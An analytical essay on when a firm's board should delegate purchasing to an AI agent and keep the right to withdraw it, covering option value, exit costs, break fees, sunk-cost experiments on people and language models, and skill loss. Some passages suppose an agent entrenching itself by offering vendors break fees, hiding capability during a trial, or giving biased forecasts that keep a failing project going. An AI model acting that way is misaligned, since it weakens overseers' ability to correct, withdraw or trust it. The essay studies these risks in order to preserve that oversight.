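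All three can be present when the wholesaler considers its agent. Suppose delegating the purchasing saves €100,000 in the first year. In the second year it saves €400,000 with probability 0.6 or loses €500,000 with probability 0.4, and the board learns which between the two years. In units of €100,000, irrevocable delegation for both years is worth

$$1 + 0.6\times 4 - 0.4\times 5 = 1.4$$

If the board waits a year and delegates only after good news, it gives up the first year's saving but avoids any loss, which is worth $0.6\times 4 = 2.4$. If it delegates at once and can withdraw for nothing, it gets both advantages:

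$$1 + 0.6\times 4 = 3.4$$

The right to withdraw therefore adds 2.0, or €200,000, to the value of delegating now. All of it comes from the 40% chance of avoiding the loss in the second year.

A board that only checked whether expected benefits exceeded expected costs would approve the irrevocable plan, which has an expected net benefit of 1.4, and miss that waiting is worth 1.0 more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory of investment on this point in 1994. As Li (2026) summarises the theory in *Metis AI*, making an irreversible commitment with an uncertain outcome is like exercising a financial option, provided that the decision-maker can choose when to commit. Committing uses up the option, so the expected benefit has to cover the option's value as well as the direct costs.

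*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to the older quasi-option value. The two differ in the wholesaler's case. Quasi-option value is what learning adds to waiting. A board that waited and learned would expect 2.4, while a board that waited and learned nothing would delegate blindly in the second year and expect 0.4, so learning adds 2.0. Dixit and Pindyck's value is what a board gains from being able to postpone the decision. A board that had to decide now or never would expect 1.4, so being able to postpone adds 1.0. This value is lower because a board that postpones also loses a year of savings.

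Li argues that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will commit too early because they treat a decision as a one-off calculation. This is a fair criticism of a calculation that leaves out the option to wait, but the 2.4 for waiting is also an expected value. An agent will sign too many two-year contracts if it compares signing today only with never signing, but it need not have this bias if it also considers signing next year. This matters to the wholesaler because every long contract its agent signs may make the agent harder to withdraw.

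### When leaving costs money

Withdrawal is rarely free. If it costs $k$, and $k$ is below 5, the board still leaves after bad news, so revocable delegation is worth

$$1 + 0.6\times 4 - 0.4k = 3.4 - 0.4k$$

Once $k$ reaches 5, withdrawing costs at least as much as the loss it would prevent, so the right to withdraw is worth nothing and the value returns to 1.4.

| Plan | Expected value, in units of €100,000 |
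|---|---|
| Delegate irrevocably | 1.4 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 2.4 |
| Delegate now, exit cost 0 | 3.4 |
| Delegate now, exit cost 1 | 3.0 |
| Delegate now, exit cost 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Delegate now, exit cost 4 | 1.8 |

Delegating now beats waiting only if leaving costs less than €250,000. The board puts the probability of leaving at 0.4, so it should be willing to pay up to €40,000 in advance to lower the exit cost by €100,000, for example by keeping a former buyer in practice.

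The relevant exit cost is the one the board will face when the news arrives. In the earlier example, leaving cost €60,000 in month 3 but €250,000 in month 15, because the deployment had become entrenched. A board that used the month 3 figure would value delegation at about €316,000. If the news came in month 15, the true value would be €240,000, no more than the value of waiting.

The board also has to recognise when the agent is bad. If its review reaches the right verdict with probability $a$, whether the agent is good or bad, freely revocable delegation is worth $4.4a-1$. This is about 2.5 at $a=0.8$, compared with 3.4 if its reviews were always right. Below about $a=0.55$, the board would do better to ignore its reviews, and its right to withdraw would be worth nothing even at no exit cost. A board that loses real authority because it knows less about purchasing therefore gains less from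 being able to fire its purchasing agent.

The example so far assumes that the board learns the same amount whether or not it delegates. Sometimes, though, it can learn only by trying the agent out. Waiting is then worth only 0.4, the value of delegating blindly in the second year, and never delegating is worth 0. Irrevocable delegation is worth more than either, at 1.4. The board therefore has no reason to wait, but being able to withdraw still adds up to 2.0.

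A trial may do better than either. Suppose the agent handles a tenth of the purchasing in the first year, and the board learns as much from this as it would from handing over all of it. If savings and exit costs also shrink to a tenth, the trial is worth $0.1 + 2.4 - 0.04k$. With an exit cost of 4, that is about 2.3, compared with 1.8 for full delegation. This assumes that an agent spending €100,000 a month will behave the same way with €1 million, which the board would need to check.

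### Handing control back and forth

A principal can also take a task back and delegate it again later. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who moves a project between a human-directed mode, which is more reliable but costly, and a cheaper autonomous mode. The supervisor pays a fee for each handover and, in the human-directed mode, also decides how much effort to put into checking.

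The model assumes that errors come in clusters, because an agent that misreads a situation may build on its mistake. In simplified form, the error rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{s<t}\phi(t-s)$$

where $\mu$ is the normal rate and each past error, at time $s$, adds an amount $\phi$ that fades with time. If an agent normally makes one error a month and a fresh error adds half an error a month, the rate just after two quick errors is two a month. A recent error is therefore a reason to take over now, and a quiet period a reason to delegate again.

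Yan and colleagues found some evidence of such clusters in records of coding agents. They fitted models to some of 163 work sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. Models that included the history of errors predicted the test sessions better than models without it. They call the analysis exploratory, and the error labels were provisional.

They then trained a supervising program in a simulation. It scored −93.6 when it started in the autonomous mode, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. It scored −94.7 when it started in the human-directed mode, compared with −96.0 for keeping the human in charge throughout. The best split of time between human and AI control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the program started with the AI in charge, it put humans in charge 0.9% of the time if past errors had half their baseline effect, 46% at the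 baseline and 74% at one and a half times the baseline.

A higher handover fee made the starting mode last longer, whichever mode it was, because the supervisor switches only when the expected gain from switching exceeds the fee. If $A$ is the expected gain from human control over the rest of the project and $\chi$ is the fee, the supervisor takes over from the agent only when $A>\chi$ and delegates to it only when $A<-\chi$. With a fee of €50,000 and an expected gain of €30,000 from human control, the wholesaler would keep its human buyers if they still had the job, but would also keep the agent if it had already replaced them.

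The simulation probably understates this effect for long deployments. Its fee is fixed and the same in both directions, whereas entrenchment makes leaving the agent more expensive over time but doesn't make delegating harder. Yan and colleagues also assume that checking weakens the build-up of errors and that the supervisor sees errors promptly. The supervisor controls only how soon a handover is likely to happen, so the model doesn't cover emergency stops.

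### Plans that a later board would abandon

An extra option can hurt a decision-maker when other people act on what they expect her to do. If she has only nature to deal with, she can ignore the option and lose nothing. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that extra options can hurt governments in this way. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize calls this a time consistency problem, which affects many policies that a government chooses step by step, such as tax rates.

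Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. Take two periods with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, public decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an agreed measure of social welfare $S$. People look ahead, so $x_1$ depends partly on $\pi_2$. By the second period $x_1$ lies in the past, and the government chooses $\pi_2$ so that

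$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0$$

The best plan made in advance satisfies a different condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

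The extra term is the effect of the second period's policy on what people do in the first. A government that decides afresh in the second period leaves this term out. It takes the whole future into account, so it isn't being short-sighted, but it has no reason to consider how expectations of its choice shaped decisions people have already made.

Patents are one of Kydland and Prescott's examples. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but people who expect this will invent less. Similarly, in their model of inflation, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. People come to expect a government to try to raise inflation for this reason, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that this was surprising because the problem arises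 even when every household is identical, without a greedy ruler or conflict among citizens to explain it.

The wholesaler's board could face the same difficulty. In month 1 it wants vendors to adapt their systems to the agent, but by month 12 it may want to drop the agent. Vendors who foresee this won't adapt, so the board might do better if it couldn't change its mind.

But Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example supports the opposite kind of commitment. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there. Once houses go up, its best response is to build dams and levees, and people who know this build the houses. A law against building would prevent the problem. Similarly, the wholesaler's sales team might promise customers next-day delivery that only the agent can arrange, expecting the board to protect those promises later. Each promise raises the exit cost, until keeping the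 agent becomes the board's best choice. A rule against such promises would help, because it would bind the firm in a way that leaves it able to withdraw the agent.

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, also find a reason to restrict what people do early on. In their model, activities such as burning fuel bring benefits now but add to a stock. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe may occur at a rate $\Delta$. Nobody knows where the tipping point is. With probability $q$ it is at zero, so the danger has been present from the beginning, and otherwise it lies at some higher level. While nothing goes wrong, the probability that the danger is already present falls to

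$$q(t)=\frac{q\,e^{-\Delta t}}{1-q+q\,e^{-\Delta t}}$$

With $q=0.4$ and a rate of 0.05 a month, 15 quiet months lower the probability to 24%. An ideal planner would take this decline into account, but in the model a series of officials hold power in turn and ignore it. Each starts with the same belief $p$ and controls policy only briefly.

If $p$ is larger than $q$, these officials are too pessimistic. They need a cap on early activity because someone who thinks the tipping point has already passed sees little to gain from restraint. Guillouet and Martimort prove that an early cap helps in this case if the higher tipping point is either close enough or far enough away. If the officials are too optimistic, a minimum level of activity may help instead.

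For the wholesaler, the tipping point could be the share of purchasing beyond which nobody else can take over from the agent. A director who joins in month 15 and assumes the firm has already passed that point has little reason not to give the agent the remaining purchasing. A cap on the agent's share in the first year would limit the damage from this reasoning. This is only an analogy, since the model is about environmental damage and assumes that a catastrophe ends all further benefits. The model also depends on officials who don't learn from the past, and Guillouet and Martimort expect institutions with better memories to need blunt caps less.

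Some plans also seem to call for commitment because they are worth little when half done. Suppose the agent proposes merging three warehouses, at €5,000 a month for a year, to save €150,000 at the end. The firm gains €90,000 if the project is completed. But suppose that at each of the 11 monthly meetings before then, there is a 10% chance that the board cancels for a reason unrelated to the project's merits, such as a new director's taste. The project then has only a 31% chance of completion and an expected gain of about €11,000. With three quarterly meetings instead, each carrying the same 10% risk, the expected gain is about €58,000. The board can therefore protect a long project by reviewing it less often, without giving up the right to cancel. Cancellations prompted by real bad news are not a defect, because the right to cancel is valuable for allowing them.

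### Partners who have to invest first

The difficulty with vendors is easier to resolve than Kydland and Prescott's argument might suggest. Suppose a vendor could spend €30,000 linking its stock system to the agent, and would earn an extra €45,000 if the agent stayed for the full mandate. The agent has a 60% chance of staying, so the vendor expects to earn only €27,000 and refuses to invest. If the board promised never to withdraw the agent, the vendor would invest, but the board would give up an option worth as much as €200,000.

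A break fee is much cheaper. If the wholesaler promises to pay $f$ on withdrawal, then in units of €10,000 the vendor breaks even when

$$0.6\times 4.5 + 0.4f = 3$$

This gives $f=0.75$, or €7,500. The wholesaler expects to pay the fee with probability 0.4, an expected cost of €3,000. It should offer the fee if it expects to gain more than €3,000 from the link. A fee of €45,000 would be too high, because the vendor would then invest even in a plan that was almost certain to fail.

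Break fees add to the exit cost. With 31 vendors on the same terms, withdrawal would trigger €232,500 in fees, close to the €250,000 exit cost at which delegating now stops being better than waiting. The wholesaler could instead pay each vendor €3,000 once its link works, which has the same expected cost and is just enough for the vendor to break even. This money is already spent when the board considers withdrawal, so it doesn't add to the exit cost. However, the wholesaler pays it even if the agent stays and the vendor would have done well anyway.

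The partner who can end the arrangement may also be an outside company. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study a user who lets an AI agent act through her account on a platform, much as the wholesaler's agent might buy through an online marketplace. The user, the agent's provider and the platform all invest before they bargain over the gains. Zhang and Xu compare three regimes:

- Under platform control, the platform can shut the agent out after the others have invested, and so demand a larger share. Economists call this hold-up. The user and the provider foresee it and invest less.
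- Under user control, the platform can't refuse the agent. But the provider bears only part of the cost of fraud or leaked data, so it spends too little on safety.
- Under certified delegation, the platform has to admit agents that meet a verifiable risk standard and may refuse the rest.

In the bargaining, the provider receives

$$\varphi_A=\tfrac16\left[2V_G+v_{UA}+v_{AP}-2v_{UP}\right]$$

Here $V_G$ is the net value all three create together, and the other terms are what each pair could create alone: user and agent, agent and platform, and user and platform. Under platform control, $v_{UA}$ is zero. User control makes it positive, but the provider gets only a sixth of any increase, so the effect on investment is small.

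| | Agent provider's investment | Loss compared with the best possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 1.89 | 0 |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.5% |

In this example, removing the platform's veto recovers only two percentage points. Certification does more because the provider has to invest enough to meet the standard. Zhang and Xu stress that they chose the numbers for illustration. A single investment variable covers both usefulness and safety, so the model can't separate the two effects. The published percentages also don't quite follow from the inputs. Putting the listed investments into the model's formulas gives losses of about 21%, 20% and 12% (before certification costs). The ranking stays the same, but the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

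Zhang and Xu define the user's delegation as revocable from the start. They recommend a commitment that binds the platform, which loses its right to refuse a compliant agent for being automated. The wholesaler could therefore want a firm promise of access from its marketplace while keeping its own right to dismiss the agent.

### Authority on loan

Delegation is hard to make irrevocable inside an organisation. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority stays at the top because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The boss can only lend decision rights. The loan lasts as long as both sides gain from a relational contract, a promise they keep because they would lose more in future dealings by breaking it than they would gain now.

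Suppose the board has told vendors that it will honour whatever the agent agrees with them. In month 3, overturning one deal would save €30,000, but vendors would respond with terms that cost the firm €4,000 a month. With 21 months left in the mandate, the total cost would be €84,000, so the board keeps its word. In month 17, with seven months left, the cost would be €28,000, which is less than the saving, so the board overturns the deal. Vendors who expect this may ask for written guarantees well before then. An informal promise is weakest near the end of a fixed mandate, unless the firm cares about its reputation for other reasons.

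A board resolution that declares an AI agent's mandate irrevocable does not make it so, because the next board can repeal the resolution. To bind itself, the board would have to give an outsider an enforceable right, for example in a contract, or put the money beyond its own reach, for example by locking payments into an immutable smart contract.

Lending authority also has less effect on an AI agent's effort than on an employee's. A buyer whose boss keeps overruling her may stop looking for good deals. Today's agents will presumably keep looking even when overruled, so the board's promise not to overrule them matters mainly to the people who deal with them.

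### Commitment when the agent's aims are uncertain

The case for an irrevocable plan becomes weaker when the board doesn't know what the agent is trying to achieve. Let $B$ be everything the firm gains by making the plan irrevocable, such as better terms from vendors. If the agent turns out badly with probability $1-p$, and the board could then avoid a loss $D$ by paying the exit cost $k$, irrevocability is worthwhile only if

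$$B > (1-p)(D-k)$$

In the first example, with an exit cost of €100,000, $B$ has to exceed €160,000. If 2 percentage points of the 40% risk are for a much worse outcome, such as an agent gradually diverting €10 million to a vendor it favours, $B$ has to exceed €350,000. A small doubt about the agent's aims can therefore matter more than a large doubt about its skill. This assumes that the board would notice the diversion in time. If it wouldn't, the right to withdraw gives no protection against that loss, and the board should ask whether to delegate at all.

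One argument for commitment is that the board may dismiss a good agent by mistake. This argument is strongest when people have good reason to trust the agent more than the board, which they don't if the agent's aims are unknown. If the board's reviews are right 80% of the time and there is no exit cost, there is a 12% chance that the agent is good and the board dismisses it, which costs €400,000, and a 32% chance that the agent is bad and the board dismisses it, which saves €500,000. The right to withdraw is therefore still worth about €112,000.

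Vendors still need protection, but they don't need an irrevocable plan. As the chance $p$ that the agent will stay falls, the break fee that makes the vendor's investment worthwhile rises:

$$f=\frac{3-4.5p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is 50%, the break fee is €15,000 per vendor, and it never exceeds the €30,000 the vendor would invest, however low $p$ falls. For 31 vendors at 50%, the fees total €465,000, nearly all of the €500,000 loss that withdrawal is supposed to prevent. Break fees are therefore most expensive when there are serious doubts about the agent, which is when the board most needs to be able to withdraw. This favours paying vendors at the start instead.

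Break fees are also riskier when the agent negotiates them. An agent that gained from staying on could offer generous fees in contract after contract, and each would look like ordinary business. This could also happen without any intent to stay on. If the agent's goal is low prices during the mandate, and vendors give discounts in return for protection against withdrawal, it will keep agreeing to fees that it never expects to pay. The board should therefore keep the decision to offer fees.

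The time-consistency argument still applies, but more narrowly. Kydland and Prescott's result holds even when the government knows its objective and the effects of its policies. A board that changes its mind about an agent whose aims are uncertain, by contrast, has often learned something, and a rule that made it ignore the evidence would make that learning useless. But the board can commit to conditions instead of an outcome. If it announces that it will keep the agent for 24 months unless an outside auditor finds undisclosed payments, or prices more than 3% above the market, vendors can estimate the risk and plan for it. This works only for faults that somebody thought of in advance, so the board would still want a general right to withdraw, perhaps with compensation.

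Commitments that restrict the agent work better. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how a designer should set rules for an agent whose preferences and abilities are unknown. They assume the agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. The designer tests the agent, then decides which actions to permit.

If more capable agents are also less biased, the designer wants to give them wider permissions, so they have every reason to show what they can do. Less capable agents can't imitate them, so testing works as well as if the designer had known each agent's type from the start. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer wants to give them narrower permissions, so they pretend to be less capable. Bergemann and colleagues find that asking such agents about themselves is futile, and that the designer does best by giving every agent the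 same fixed set of permitted actions.

This matters for the trial in which the agent handles a tenth of the purchasing, because the trial's value depended on the assumption that the agent would behave the same way later. If a capable agent can hold back during the trial, good results may not justify wider permissions, and a fixed spending limit could be better than one that rises with performance. Bergemann and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. The result about testing comes from a stylised example in which an action is a single number and the loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so the wholesaler can't use it to decide where to set the limit.

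## Sunk costs and the reluctance to stop

A board that is free to withdraw an agent may still delay because of what it has already spent on it. A sunk cost is one that can no longer be recovered, so it is not in itself a reason to continue. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that sunk costs influence people's decisions anyway, and researchers have recently begun to test whether the same is true of language models.

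### Money spent, the cost of finishing and the cost of stopping

Suppose a large company has an AI agent move its customer records from an old computer system to a new one, a job called a migration. The migration has used €8 million so far. Finishing it will cost another €4 million, and the company now expects the result to be worth only €3 million. Stopping would cost €0.5 million in cancelled contracts and repairs to the old system. In millions, the company's choices are worth

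$$\text{finish: } 3-4=-1 \qquad \text{stop: } -0.5$$

so it should stop. If the agent had already dismantled much of the old system, stopping might cost €2 million, and finishing would be better. The €8 million matters in neither case. Including it would lower both results by 8 and leave the difference between them unchanged.

Here, the expected loss from continuing ($L$ in the earlier withdrawal rule) is €1 million, and the exit cost ($K$) is €0.5 million or €2 million. Past spending can still affect the decision. If part of the €8 million paid for dismantling the old system, it raised $K$, and the company should count that increase as a cost of stopping.

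The €8 million also went into the migration, not the agent. If outside contractors could finish the job for €3.4 million, including the handover, revoking the agent and finishing without it would be worth −€0.4 million, better than either other choice. A board that thinks of the €8 million as its investment in the agent may overlook this option.

### Experiments on people

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what has already been invested. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play a financial executive. Some gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, learned how it had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after a predecessor had made the first. The students gave the most to the original division when they had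 chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

This result has a poor replication record. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two attempts in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. In 2021, Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. The catalogue classes the other attempt, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022, as mixed.

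Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of past spending more directly. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a faster, cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish. When the airline had spent nothing and an employee proposed building such a plane for $1 million, only 10 of 60 agreed.

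The two questions differ in more than the sunk cost, because $1 million buys the last tenth of a $10 million plane in one and a whole $1 million plane in the other. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and raised the price of the new plane to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. But these students had to spend $10 million on a plane that the students in the sunk-cost version could finish for $1 million, so neither comparison holds both the plane and the remaining cost fixed.

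Another of their questions is even less convincing. Students imagined having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expecting to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning a free trip to one of the two places, 44 of 86 also chose the more expensive one. They had spent nothing, so something else must explain their choice. Perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

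In the best-known experiment, Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets for a university theatre at $15, $13 or $8, assigning the price at random. Buyers who paid the full price used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the early difference was significant only on one-tailed tests.

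Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, point out that the theatre prices could also have affected how good people thought the plays were. To avoid this, they told 1,806 people in advance that the price of a ticket to a counting task would be set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. People spent 13.8 minutes on the task on average, and those who paid $2 more kept going for about 1.1 minutes longer. This small effect was of borderline statistical significance.

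Other tests with real choices gave different results. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) let people who had worked to earn a lottery ticket swap it for a strictly better one, and 23% refused. About a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to value what they own. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) found no standard sunk-cost bias when participants decided whether to continue a project. A board therefore shouldn't assume that past spending will distort its judgement nearly as much as the plane question suggests.

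Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is one explanation for the effect where it occurs. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, but each further euro lost hurts less than the one before. For illustration, let a gain of $x$ million have a value of $\sqrt{x}$ and a loss of $x$ million a value of $-2\sqrt{x}$. Suppose the finished migration has a 30% chance of being worth €10 million and is otherwise worth nothing, which gives the expected €3 million.

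| | Stop | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| The manager has written off the €8 million | −1.41 | −2.07 |
| The manager still hopes to recover it | −5.83 | −5.70 |

A manager who measures gains and losses from today prefers to stop, but one who still counts the €8 million as a loss to be undone prefers to finish, because the 30% chance of nearly recovering it outweighs the pain of losing another €4 million.

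Arkes and Blumer thought that people honour sunk costs because they do not want to appear wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* replicated two of three studies from Arkes's later work on this motive. A new decision-maker might have less to justify, and Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) found conditional support in a working organisation for having different people make the first decision and later ones. But in eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Olivola (2018) found that people also honour costs that someone else has paid. So a director who joins the board in month 15 might still be reluctant to waste her predecessors' money.

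### When persistence is reasonable

Continuing after heavy spending isn't always a mistake. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that it is often rational to consider sunk costs because of the information they carry, the decision-maker's reputation, or limits on money and time.

Past spending can help predict the remaining cost when nobody knows how much a project will need. Suppose the migration's total cost is equally likely to be any whole number of millions from 1 to 12. At the start, the company expects to spend €6.5 million. If it has spent €8 million without finishing, it is close to completion because it needs only €1 million to €4 million more, or €2.5 million on average.

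But past spending can also lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose there is an even chance that the migration is impossible, and that otherwise each million spent has a 50% chance of completing it. If eight million has been spent without success, the probability that the migration is possible has fallen to about 0.4%. An earlier version of McAfee and colleagues' paper, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, says that the amount spent is irrelevant to a rational decision only in the special case where the chance of completion never changes.

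Limited funds can also make it sensible to continue a project. Suppose finishing it costs €4 million and brings in €5 million, while a ready-made replacement costs €6 million and brings in €9 million. A company with €10 million left should buy the replacement, but one with only €5 million left that can't borrow should finish the project. Limited time has a similar effect, because a new system introduced near the end of a mandate has few months to repay its setup cost.

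A reputation for finishing what it starts may get a company better terms from its partners. If finishing the migration would preserve terms worth €0.6 million, the value of finishing would rise from −€1 million to −€0.4 million, just above the −€0.5 million for stopping. The benefit counts only if it goes to the company, since a manager may gain from defending a project that the company would do better to drop.

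Poor memory is another reason sunk costs can make people reluctant to stop. *Mnemonomics* (2011) considers a decision-maker who may not remember why she began a project. If she remembers spending a lot on it, she can infer that it once looked promising. In the paper's experiment, a high sunk cost normally made participants less eager to complete a project, but it made them more eager when the experimenters limited what participants could remember.

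The €8 million is unrecoverable whichever of these arguments the company makes. The arguments apply when past spending is evidence about the future or limits what the company can still do, and each can be checked. For example, a company that says it is continuing because the migration is nearly finished should be able to show which parts already work.

### Experiments on language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up people's reluctance to stop. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini and found the opposite of escalation. When the division the model had chosen did badly, the model gave it an average of only $4.65 million of the next $20 million. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the first choice. After good results, the original division received about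 $14 million, whoever had chosen it.

The model behaved very differently in pairs. Barkett and colleagues had two copies exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment before deciding. The pairs escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when the two decided as equals.

At least one of the published averages must be wrong. One division's average share is given as 49% over all the trials, but as 46% and 99% for the two kinds of pair, which would make about 73% overall. The experiment also included no pairs whose first investment had succeeded, so it doesn't show how much of the result was a response to failure.

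In their last experiment, Barkett and colleagues told the model to play a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. The executive's stock options depended on that division, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college tuition. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The stock options gave him a personal reason to support the division whatever he had spent on it. The experiment had no comparison group with the same options but no history with the division, so we can't tell how much sunk costs contributed to this apparently strong escalation.

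More recent tests also give mixed results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports essentially no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. The experiment varied the story, whether the prompt named the effect, and the personality the model was told to adopt. The effect was exactly zero in nine of the 12 combinations and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people. However, the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which an agent on a real task has to work out for itself.

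*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to that situation. The experimenters gave search agents a ready-made record of tool calls that had led to dead ends, then measured how often the agents switched to a different strategy. Alibaba's Qwen model switched much less often after only two dead ends. The other models' switching rates fell less or not at all. The agents hadn't done the failed searches themselves, but this may matter less for a language model than for a person, because in a new session an agent's own past work also reaches it only as text.

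On this evidence, persistence depends on the model and the setting, and we can learn little about a long deployment from testing a single model on one clear question. The purchasing agent works with sub-agents and reads a long record of its own decisions, conditions closer to those in which some models persisted. None of these experiments lasted for months or gave the model a real budget.

### How a board and its agent could keep each other going

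A board that is reluctant to stop a deployment and an agent that persists with a failing task could make each other's errors worse. This is an inference from the separate experiments on people and models, none of which studied a principal and an agent together during a long task that was failing.

The board usually gets its forecasts from the agent, so the agent's bias can add to the board's own. In the migration example, finishing was worth −€1 million at a 30% chance of a €10 million result, while stopping was worth −€0.5 million. The company should finish only if the chance of success is above 35%. If the agent is biased toward its current plan and reports 34%, finishing appears to be worth −€0.6 million, and a board that accepts the report still stops. A board that adds 4 points of its own to an accurate forecast would stop too. But if the agent reports 34% and the board adds 4 points,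 the estimate is 38%, finishing appears to be worth −€0.2 million, and the migration continues.

The board could plausibly make an error of this size. Arkes and Blumer found that students gave the radar-proof plane an average 41% chance of financial success when the company had already invested in it, and 34% when it hadn't. They couldn't tell whether this optimism caused people to continue or resulted from their decision to continue.

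The board's decision could then affect the agent, whose notes now record that the board reviewed the migration and approved another €4 million. In a later session, the agent may read this as evidence that the plan is sound, or as a firmer instruction to finish. If it then sends the board a more confident report, the board may treat that as new evidence too. But the board's approval relied on the agent's first report, so both would be counting the same information twice. A second agent working as an equal partner might make the same mistake.

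Ignoring past spending altogether wouldn't solve this. Suppose the agent forecasts at every review that finishing will cost €4 million and bring in €5 million. A board that considered only future costs and returns would approve each time, even after the agent had spent €4 million without its forecast changing. The board can't recover that money, but it should trust the next forecast less, because €4 million of work has not brought completion any closer.

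## Losing the ability to do the work without the system

A board that has overcome its reluctance to stop an agent still needs someone to take over the work. When the wholesaler delegated its purchasing, it had five experienced buyers and could have returned the work to them the next day. A year later it may no longer be able to, even though nobody decided to give up that option.

### How a deployment removes its own fallback

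The buyers get out of practice because the agent does the buying. Some of them leave, and the firm has little reason to replace them while purchasing runs well. The firm also rebuilds its procedures around the agent. Placing an order takes the agent almost no effort, so it may split purchases into small daily orders, which save storage space but are too many for people to process by hand. Vendors may close the telephone line the buyers used.

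These losses multiply. Let $s$ be the share of their former output that the remaining buyers can still manage, $n$ the share of the buyers who are still at the firm, and $r$ the share of today's work that all five could have handled in full practice. Without the agent, the firm can then do a share

$$C = s\,n\,r$$

of its purchasing. By month 15, two of the five buyers have left, so $n$ is 0.6. If $s$ is also 0.6 and $r$ is 0.5, $C$ is 0.18, or about seven of the agent's 40 orders a day. A test of the buyers' skill would show a loss of 40%, while the firm has lost 82% of its capacity.

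The three factors also recover at different rates. Practice might restore a buyer's speed in weeks, but hiring takes months, and new procedures depend partly on the vendors. An organisation whose own staff have forgotten everything can still have a good fallback if, for instance, a second system or an outside purchasing firm is ready to take over.

Hiring buyers gets harder if other firms delegate too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer junior staff. If the whole trade stops training buyers, the wholesaler will have trouble finding any, however well it looks after its own buyers. That would also raise its exit cost, though it wouldn't count as entrenchment.

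Most research on the subject concerns $s$, the skill of individuals.

### A model with two stable outcomes

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, model a person who repeatedly either does a task herself or gives it to an AI system. Her skill $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect, and she delegates with probability $p$. The AI has a fixed skill $\theta_a$. Doing the task with skill $\theta$ causes a loss of $(1-\theta)^2$. Skill and delegation then change at the rates

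$$\dot\theta=\theta(1-\theta)\bigl[(1-p)(1-\theta)-\Delta p\,\theta\bigr]$$

$$\dot p=\kappa\,p(1-p)\bigl[(1-\theta)^2-(1-\theta_a)^2\bigr]$$

In the first equation, she learns when she does the task and forgets when the AI does it, and $\Delta$ is the strength of forgetting. In the second, she delegates more when her loss is larger than the AI's, and $\kappa$ is how fast she adjusts. The factors $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $p(1-p)$ slow these changes when $\theta$ and $p$ are near 0 or 1.

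Without AI, $p$ is 0 and her skill always rises toward 1. With it there are two stable outcomes. In one she is perfect and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill left and delegates everything. A boundary divides the starting points that lead to one from those that lead to the other. For a person exactly as skilled as the AI, it lies at

$$p^\dagger=\frac{1-\theta_a}{1-(1-\Delta)\theta_a}$$

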